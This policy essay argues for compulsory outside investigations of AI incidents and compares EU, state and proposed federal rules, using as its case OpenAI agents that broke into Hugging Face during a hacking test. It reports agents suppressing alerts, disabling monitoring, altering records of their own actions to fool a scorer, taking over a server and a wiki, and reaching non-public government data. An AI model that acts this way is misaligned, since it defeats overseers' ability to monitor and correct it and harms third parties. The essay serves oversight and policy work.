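If an investigation costs the developer $5 million and an unreported incident has a 25 per cent chance of discovery, the penalty for not reporting must exceed $20 million for concealment to cost more, on average, than reporting. If the incident stays inside the developer's network and the chance is only 2 per cent, the penalty must exceed $250 million. Few legislatures would set a fine that high for failing to report a near miss. They could instead protect employees who report incidents, which makes discovery more likely, or start with a short inquiry, which would cost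 less.

Voluntary investigation can also reduce candour. Wijk and colleagues worried about discouraging future invitations, and this affected how they worded their report. A mandate would remove most of that worry for incidents serious enough to trigger the mandate. Investigators would still need an invitation to examine less serious incidents, so they would still have a reason to be tactful.

### What California alleges

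On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed its role in the break-in. By 4 August, 15 state attorneys general had told the company to preserve its records, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Alabama's attorney general announced a subpoena on 24 August in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), but OpenAI still published its technical report two days later.

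California also issued subpoenas, then sued in November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and of creating a public nuisance, which in California law means a harm to a whole community. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that no court has ruled on either claim. Myrow's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (2026) reports some of the company's replies.

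| California's allegation | What supports or disputes it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing | The state says OpenAI admitted this to its investigators. These are cases that the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks |
| The attack on Hugging Face was entirely foreseeable | OpenAI has published earlier warning signs, but says the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified |
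| OpenAI obstructed the state's inquiry | OpenAI denies this and says it briefed the attorney general's office several times |
| Other incidents were serious too, including access to non-public data on Australian government websites | OpenAI says it has found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face break-in |

The figure of 80 is the hardest of these claims to interpret, because "lost control" could mean that an agent broke into another organisation's computers or that it briefly reached a forbidden website. Without a list of the cases, outsiders cannot tell how many would deserve an investigation.

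The lawsuit gives other developers a reason to publish less, because what they disclose could be used against them. The state draws on OpenAI's own disclosures, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the complaint cites, for example, OpenAI's announcement in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

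The financial risk depends on what the court counts as a violation. California wants up to $2,500 from each defendant for each one. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the total would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000,

which is trivial for OpenAI. The court could count many more violations, though, since the state also complains of misleading statements to the public. It also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct and to change how it works.

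California's experience also shows that a subpoena may not produce much. The complaint says OpenAI sent mostly public material, along with redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If so, this is partly because the attorney general can use whatever he gets to seek penalties, which gives OpenAI good reason to hand over only what the law requires. Investigators who could not punish OpenAI might meet less resistance, but they would still need a court to enforce their demands if it refused.

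Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that a lawsuit could eventually force out a fuller account through discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant evidence. Myrow adds that this depends on the two sides not settling before trial. Anyone who opposes a compulsory safety inquiry because it would be slow and hostile should compare it with a lawsuit as well as with a quiet internal review.

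### What outsiders might leak

An investigator of the July break-in could learn how the agents escaped, which attackers would want to know. The investigator could also learn how OpenAI trains its models and what its unreleased models can do, which competitors would want to know. Competitors could also use a model's chain of thought to help train their own models, which is one reason developers guard it. OpenAI even removed part of one agent's chosen name from the outside report because it considered the name commercially sensitive.

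The added risk depends more on where the evidence goes than on how many people see it. Suppose that 200 employees can already read the transcripts and that each has a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking them in a given year. The chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.999^200 ≈ 18.1%.

Three equally careful outsiders who read the transcripts on the developer's own computers raise this to about 18.4 per cent. If they also copy the transcripts to their own network, with a 5 per cent chance of a break-in, it rises to about 22.5 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why working on the developer's premises removes much of the extra risk.

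Investigators seldom need to take away the developer's most valuable secrets, because they can run a model on the developer's computers without a copy of its weights. But when they work on site, the developer can see what they search for and may guess what they suspect. A legal duty to preserve the evidence before they start would reduce this problem.

Publication is easier to control than access. US law forbids the National Transportation Safety Board from publishing cockpit recordings, but lets it publish a transcript of the relevant parts. The METR and Redwood researchers did something similar when they paraphrased agents' reasoning. In a compulsory investigation, the public body rather than the developer could decide which passages to withhold. It could also withhold details of a security flaw until the developer fixed it.

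### Whether investigators can keep up

The outside report on the July break-in appeared about six weeks after the attack ended. By early September, OpenAI already had a new flagship model. A full investigation of the kind METR proposes could easily finish after the developer had replaced the model involved, but its findings about management or training could still be useful.

Developers don't have to wait for an investigation's findings before making repairs. OpenAI rebuilt its shared server within days in early July. But a quick repair can destroy evidence. Crash investigators have to keep people away from the wreckage, but a software company can usually copy its records and the state of a server before changing anything. A mandate could require that copy and otherwise leave the developer free to act. The copy would have to include logs and settings that engineers might not think to save.

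Staffing may limit investigations more than time does. The outside inquiry into the July break-in had three people on OpenAI's premises for six days, or 18 person-days, plus work elsewhere. The same on-site effort for each of the 80 incidents in California's complaint, all from one company, would take 1,440 person-days, or about six and a half people for a year. If each case instead took three people two months, the total would be about 44 people for a year, roughly as many as the Chemical Safety Board employs.

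No investigator could examine every reported incident in depth, and most of them probably don't warrant it. A law that required a full inquiry into each one would force investigators to rush the serious cases. A public body would do better to sort the reports, investigate a few thoroughly and check a random sample of the rest.

Preliminary reports can shorten the wait for safety findings. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, the National Transportation Safety Board took 20 months to finish its inquiry but published the basic facts in 67 days. According to the preliminary report, the car detected the woman about six seconds before impact and determined 1.3 seconds before impact that it needed to brake hard, but Uber had disabled emergency braking for whenever the computer was driving. The final report changed the times slightly and gave a more complicated account of the braking,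 but regulators and other companies could already learn from the preliminary report that the car could detect a pedestrian and fail to stop.

An early report on the July break-in would have been less reliable. When the outside researchers sent OpenAI their first draft on 1 August, they had no confident conclusions. A report due 30 days after OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face about the stolen credentials would have come out on 19 August, a week before the final reports. By then the researchers had seen most of the relevant activity, so the report could have described what the agents did, but it would have had to leave open why they did it. OpenAI and the researchers still disagreed about the reasons when they published.

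## What AI law requires now, and the choices in designing a mandate

No law set a deadline for explaining why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The EU and some American states require developers to report certain serious incidents to the authorities. The EU also expects developers to look for the cause, but it leaves that search to them.

### Europe's reporting rules

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents caused by their systems to the national authority where the incident happened. High-risk systems include software for screening job applicants and AI in medical devices, and a provider is roughly the company that built the system or sells it under its own name. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches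 of laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider normally has 15 days to report after learning of the incident, but only 10 for a death and 2 for disruption of critical infrastructure.

The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. It must tell the authority before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The authority can demand documents and training data, and sometimes source code, so it could run a serious inquiry of its own, but Article 73 doesn't require it to.

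A package of amendments known as the Omnibus has delayed these duties. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the rules for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The first date is for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and the second is for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Until then, Article 73 applies to almost nothing.

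A different rule, already in force, covers the most powerful general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Article 55 requires their developers to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets deadlines of 2 days for incidents involving critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The developer then updates its report at least every four weeks and files a final version within 60 days of resolving the incident.

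Under the code, the developer also writes a root-cause analysis, including what prompted the model's behaviour and which safeguards failed. The European Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, but it doesn't have to use this power after an incident.

### State laws, and why audits are separate

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

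- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them without authorisation, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The threshold for such a risk is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from one incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to elicit such deception don't count.

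The report must give only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. It doesn't have to give a cause. Members of the public can also submit reports, which is useful because outsiders have sometimes noticed the agents' activity first. But the reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the public will get only an anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027.

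New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It defines a critical safety incident much as California's law does, but gives developers only 72 hours to report one to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services. Officials learn about an incident sooner under the shorter deadline, though they don't learn any more about why it happened.

Several state measures deal with auditors instead. As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and AB 1405 would have created a public register of AI auditors with a way to report misconduct. Illinois's SB 315 relies on annual outside audits, which take place whether or not anything has gone wrong. If the auditor visits in March and an agent breaks into another company's systems in July, the next audit is eight months away and will check the developer's compliance.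 These measures could increase the number of people able to investigate incidents, but they don't assign anyone to do it.

The main incident rules compare as follows:

| | EU, Article 73 | EU, Article 55 and the code | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Serious incident with a high-risk system | Serious incident with a very powerful general-purpose model | One of four kinds of critical safety incident | Much the same as California |
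| Deadline | 2, 10 or 15 days | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under the code | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Investigator | The provider | The developer | None specified | None specified |
| State powers | Access to documents and training data, and orders to fix or withdraw the system | Demands for information, model evaluations and fines | Civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation | Civil penalties of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
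| Publication | No public incident report required | No public incident report required | Anonymised annual summary | Annual report by the new office |
| Start date | December 2027 or August 2028 in practice | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

### Two proposed federal boards

Congress is considering two bills to create boards that would investigate incidents themselves. Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced one of them, the Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act, on 24 September 2026. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the board could subpoena witnesses and would employ engineers, malware analysts and forensic experts. It would also examine near misses and gaps in federal oversight, but it would not assign legal fault.

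Accounts of the bill differ on which attacks it covers. Johnson says it covers attacks by AI agents that affect federal systems or critical infrastructure. ExecutiveGov says it covers federal civilian systems and non-federal ones, "particularly" those that support critical infrastructure. If ExecutiveGov is right, the board could investigate an attack on almost any company. The board would have to publish its findings and recommendations, and would run a voluntary, anonymised system for reporting near misses.

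Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, introduced a separate review-board bill, the ROOT CAUSE Act, on 18 November 2026. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, connects it with a series of technology outages, so AI agents are only part of the reason for it. The board would sit inside the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend federal networks and critical infrastructure, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*. Like Markey's board, it could not regulate companies or assign liability.

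The Luttrell–Torres board would need a majority vote to open an investigation, using published selection criteria, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. After a faulty CrowdStrike update disabled computers around the world in 2024, Torres had called for a stricter approach, telling MeriTalk that there should be "an automatic process" of federal investigation after a cyber event.

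Both boards are designed for cyber incidents, which leaves out many AI failures. The GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users involved no security breach, so neither board would have had an obvious reason to examine it. An AI system that gave patients dangerous medical advice would probably fall outside both boards' remits too.

### Bills that report, restrict or punish

Most of the other bills would give the government more information about incidents or more control over AI, but would not require anyone to investigate the cause.

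Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, has proposed the AI Incident Reporting Act. According to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, the bill would give developers of models the Commerce Department designates seven days to report dangerous activity, including a model's attempts to evade human oversight. Developers could file an incomplete report and add to it later. Commerce would have to notify congressional leaders of the most serious cases within 48 hours. A still lighter proposal, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333*, would have NIST, a federal standards institute, support voluntary reporting of AI flaws.

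The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of a powerful system. It applies to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, if the operator offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them the year before. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), companies would have 15 days to report a covered incident, but the bill excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing".

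Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, have two relevant bills. *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents* (Sabin, 2026) reported the first on 3 September, six days before its formal announcement. According to *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026), the bill would have NIST write standards for finding AI agents on a network, identifying who runs them and cutting off their access. Federal agencies and contractors would have to apply these safeguards when buying and using agents. The standards might have helped a company like Hugging Face notice an intruder, but they wouldn't explain the cause of the intrusion.

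Their second bill, introduced on 10 November, would have the National Security Agency review powerful models before release. The review period would be 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Such reviews could prevent some incidents, but the model that led the July attack was never meant for release.

The FRONTIER Act would license private verifiers and let the Commerce Department restrict or suspend development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The bill grew out of a June draft, described in Lau, Frame and Lennett's *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), that would have required the largest developers to have outside audits twice a year and to report critical incidents to regulators. The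 two duties were separate, so an incident would not have triggered an early audit.

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would also stop states from adding new duties on outside audits and incident reporting. Lori Trahan, one of its two lead sponsors, circulated a summary on 19 November that described stricter state laws as surviving, but a week later Broadband Breakfast found no bill text that matched it. If the original wording became law, states probably could not try compulsory investigations while Congress decided whether to require them.

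The main incident bills would treat some typical failures like this:

| Failure | Markey's board | Luttrell–Torres board | Moran's reporting bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent disrupts a US power grid | Could investigate | Could investigate after a majority vote | Report within seven days |
| Agents break into Hugging Face during a test | Could probably investigate | Could investigate after a majority vote | Report, if Commerce had designated the models |
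| Agents take over a German wiki | Probably outside its remit | Probably outside its remit | Possibly a report, if they evaded oversight |
| A shop's agent e-mails one customer's address to a stranger | Very unlikely to qualify | Very unlikely to qualify | Very unlikely to qualify |
| A chatbot flatters its users | Outside its remit | Outside its remit | Probably none |

### Prospects in Congress

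None of these bills had become law by early December 2026, and any that don't pass before the current Congress ends in January will have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers. At a House hearing on 2 December, they signalled plans to investigate AI companies and write new rules (Johnson, 2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*), while Republicans complained that the government wasn't enforcing existing laws. Some members thought current legislation might be enough (White, *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents*).

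Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, count 56 Democratic senators in the new Congress, four short of the 60 votes that most bills need to overcome a filibuster. President Trump, who could veto a bill, has repeatedly rejected more AI regulation. A compulsory board therefore needs Republican support, which makes the Luttrell–Torres bill more important than its modest powers suggest. According to Business Standard, OpenAI has asked for mandatory national rules that include independent assessments and incident reporting, but neither would require developers to let outsiders investigate a failure.

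### Setting the trigger

A mandate can apply only after actual harm, as most of California's categories do. This takes few resources and is fairly easy to apply, but it misses incidents like the July break-in. A list of event types, such as the EU code's "serious cybersecurity breach", covers more incidents. Legislators would need to revise the list as models failed in new ways, and investigators would have more cases to sort.

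If a board votes on which incidents to investigate, it can concentrate on those from which it expects to learn most, but a majority can also avoid an embarrassing case. One compromise would be to require a short inquiry into every incident on the list. The board would then vote on whether to go further, and would publish its reasons if it declined. The short inquiries would take staff time, but they would give outsiders some basis for judging the board's choices.

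Exclusions need as much care as the trigger. The Kill Switch Act has an exception for testing, but developers often switch off safeguards during tests of dangerous abilities. Virtualization & Cloud Review (2026) dates the draft to 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the intrusion, so the sponsors can't have had that case in mind. A better exception would cover only tests in which nothing left the isolated environment, because a model that misbehaves inside a sealed test has harmed nobody.

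The law must also specify when the reporting deadline starts to run. OpenAI's agents breached a statistics portal used by an Australian government agency in June, and OpenAI learned of it in August. Australia's prime minister said the company told him only on 10 September, through a general e-mail inbox, according to Johnson. Under a 15-day deadline that ran from discovery, OpenAI would have been more than three weeks late if it had found the breach on 1 August, but five days early if it had found it on 31 August. Such a rule gives more time to a developer that searches its records slowly. Starting the deadline at the breach would be unfair when nobody could have known about it, so a law could instead require regular searches.

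Penalties affect the trigger too, because the developer usually knows about an incident first. Suppose, as before, that an investigation costs a developer $5 million and that hidden incidents have a 25 per cent chance of discovery. California's maximum penalty of $1 million would give an expected cost of $250,000, far too little to deter concealment if a report led to an investigation. The Kill Switch Act's penalties reach $2 million a day. If they applied to each day of silence, hiding an incident for 60 days would have an expected cost of

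0.25 × 60 × $2 million = $30 million.

If the chance of discovery were only 2 per cent, the expected penalty would reach $5 million after the developer had stayed silent for 125 days. Daily fines therefore deter silence much more strongly than a single fine does.

### Choosing and paying the investigator

A board inside an existing agency can use that agency's offices, networks and security clearances, so it should be cheaper and quicker to start. It is also easier to shut down. The panel that examined Microsoft's stolen key belonged to the Department of Homeland Security, and DHS's *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023) would have established it in law and kept it within the department. Congress didn't pass the bill, and in 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the panel's members (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Call on DHS to Prioritize Cybersecurity*,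 2025).

Markey's board would be harder to abolish, but it could take much longer to set up. Its five members would need Senate confirmation and would serve five-year terms, with no more than three from one party. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has the same structure, and the administration still removed one of its members. The Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2025) published a letter asking for his reinstatement. Herr (2024) testified to a Senate committee that the United States first had a body for investigating air accidents in the 1920s but did not get its current one until the 1970s, after major arguments over its membership, size and independence. An AI board may also need several revisions.

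Licensed private firms could start sooner than a new board, but a licensing scheme would still need a rule for who picks the firm for each incident. The developer might pick a lenient one, and the regulator might have very few to choose from at first. Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace pre-release government reviews. Firms investigating an attack on a sensitive network would face the same problem.

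Investigators don't all have to come from private firms. A companion to the Luttrell–Torres bill would let CISA bring in specialists from national laboratories, universities and companies. The laboratory specialists would be especially useful because they don't compete with AI developers. There is also a precedent, since a government laboratory corrected the official explanation of the explosion on the USS Iowa. Specialists on loan from AI companies would need strict rules about which incidents they could investigate.

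Taxpayers could fund the investigations, which would risk an annual fight over the budget, or developers could pay a levy. Splitting the Chemical Safety Board's $14 million budget equally among the six companies that signed the White House accord would come to about $2.3 million each. The levy would need to be the same whether or not a company reported an incident, because a charge for each investigation would add to the cost of reporting. Such a charge would also bring back the problem that Gujarat reduced by paying auditors from a central fund.

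### Keeping the evidence and examining the model

The AI Act bans altering a system before telling the authorities, which is a simple way to preserve evidence. The delay may be short for an ordinary product, but any delay could be harmful when agents are attacking someone, so a duty to copy the evidence would work better in that case. Storing the copies costs money, and each copy adds a risk of theft.

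Routine logging costs more because it covers every run, including the vast majority that never lead to an incident. But if the duty to keep records starts only after an incident is discovered, it comes too late for a log that the developer deleted in May. A law could require short retention for ordinary records and longer retention once an alert has gone off. OpenAI would then have had to keep its records from the week of the 27 June alert, even though its staff decided not to stop the test.

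Investigators also need to be able to run a preserved model. A subpoena for documents wouldn't have let them run the research model that OpenAI encrypted after the July attack. The law would need to give investigators a right to run the model in a secure environment, and lawmakers would have to decide who controls that environment and who is responsible if the model escapes again.

Investigators can ask for several levels of access, and the cost rises steeply:

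- **Transcripts and alerts:** relatively cheap to supply.
- **Reruns of the model:** moderate computing costs, plus the work of rebuilding the original conditions.
- **Samples of training data and rewards:** moderate cost, but developers would worry most about competitors obtaining this material.
- **Ablations:** potentially far more expensive than everything else.

A mandate could guarantee the first three and let the public body decide on ablations after the investigators explain which answer the experiment might change. The developer would probably have to supply the computers, so investigators should choose the samples and reruns themselves to limit its influence.

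### Protecting testimony

Both proposed boards would avoid assigning liability, but a prosecutor or a victim's lawyer might still try to use what an engineer told them. To protect engineers, a law would have to bar this explicitly, as US aviation law bars the use of NTSB reports in damages suits.

The issue would become more urgent if Congress passed a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* reports that developers would face civil and criminal liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions. The most important question for an investigator is also what staff knew and when. An honest answer could help convict the staff member who gives it, so a sensible lawyer would tell her to say as little as possible.

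If Congress protected only what staff tell the investigators, victims would lose some useful admissions, and prosecutors might have a harder case. If it protected nothing, investigators would have to depend mostly on documents. Documents might be adequate for counting how many agents joined an attack, but they would be a poor way to find out why a team ignored an alert.

### Early reports, final reports and replies

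The EU code's timetable of a quick notice, regular updates and a final report suits an AI incident fairly well, but the reports go to the AI Office and don't have to be made public. Markey's bill would make the final report public. A preliminary report could be published earlier, and limiting it to dates, systems, actions and failed safeguards would reduce the risk of spreading a wrong explanation.

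A fixed deadline for the final report can force investigators to publish before they understand the cause. Without one, an inquiry can last until the developer has replaced the model and the staff have moved on. A reasonable compromise would be a deadline that the board could extend by publicly announcing the extension and listing the questions still open.

Developers may ignore the recommendations, since neither proposed board could order changes. Making recommendations binding would solve this, but it would turn the investigator into a regulator, so companies would fight each finding and their staff would be more guarded. Requiring a written reply to each recommendation within, say, 90 days would have much smaller drawbacks. The developer could refuse, but it would have to explain why, and another body such as the Commerce Department could decide whether to compel the change. Somebody would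 also need to test the repaired model, since a developer can accept a recommendation and carry it out badly.

### The July break-in under these laws

If all four reporting rules and Markey's board had been in force in July 2026, the deadlines would most naturally have run from 20 July, when OpenAI's staff established that its agents were responsible. The EU's general-purpose rules and California's law were actually in force at the time.

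| Rule | Would it have applied? | Who would have received a report | Due date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 73 | No, since the agents weren't a high-risk system | Nobody | None |
| EU, Article 55 and the code | Probably | The AI Office | 25 July, with an update by 22 August and a final report within 60 days of resolution |
| California, SB 53 | Doubtful | The Office of Emergency Services | 4 August |
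| New York, RAISE Act | Doubtful, for the same reason | The new state office | 23 July |
| Markey's bill | Probably | The board, if it asked | The date in any subpoena |

The EU duty is uncertain because the AI Act regulates models that a company puts on the European market, and OpenAI never meant to release the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI might have argued that the Act covered only the copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. It would still have had to report the incident, since the code covers incidents in which a model is only indirectly involved, but it might not have had to explain fully how the research model was trained.

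The American state laws fit even less well. Nobody suffered bodily harm and the damage was far below $1 billion, so the incident could have qualified only under the category for deceptive models. Some agents altered records of their own actions to fool a scorer. That category has an exception for tests, but it might not have helped OpenAI, because ExploitGym was designed to test hacking rather than deception. The state would also have had to show a materially higher catastrophic risk, however, so OpenAI would have had a decent argument that it owed neither state a report.

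A reporting law might have made the most difference after the earlier warning, on 5 July, when OpenAI learned that agents had taken control of an internal server. If the takeover had counted as an incident, New York's report would have been due on 8 July, the day before the recovered record of the attack on Hugging Face begins. The EU's would have been due on 10 July, during the attack, and California's on 20 July. A state official with one day's notice probably wouldn't have stopped the attack, but having to write the report might have made OpenAI's managers think harder about restarting the tests on 7 July, though there is no way to know.

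Markey's board could have done much more. Hugging Face isn't a federal system, but the US government treats information technology as a critical infrastructure sector, and the wider description of the bill covers non-federal systems anyway. The board could have opened an inquiry after Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July, without waiting for OpenAI. ExecutiveGov reports that its remit would include failures of incident response, so it could have questioned the staff who let the test continue on 27 June. Hawley later sent OpenAI 16 questions about the incident and requested records of how it handled rogue AI activity, with a deadline of 1 October, but a senator's letter doesn't provide a team to check the answers against the logs.

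Several questions could still have gone uninvestigated. The board could have subpoenaed training records, but published descriptions of the bill don't mention a right to run the models, so the board might not have been able to find out whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI would have written the root-cause analysis for the AI Office, and no rule would have required an outsider to repeat its search for cheating in the training data or to test whether its next model still had the same tendency.

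The agents' takeover of the German wiki in May might have fallen outside all of these rules because it caused no injury and affected only a small foreign website. The board could have learned of it through voluntary reporting, but only if OpenAI had thought it worth mentioning.
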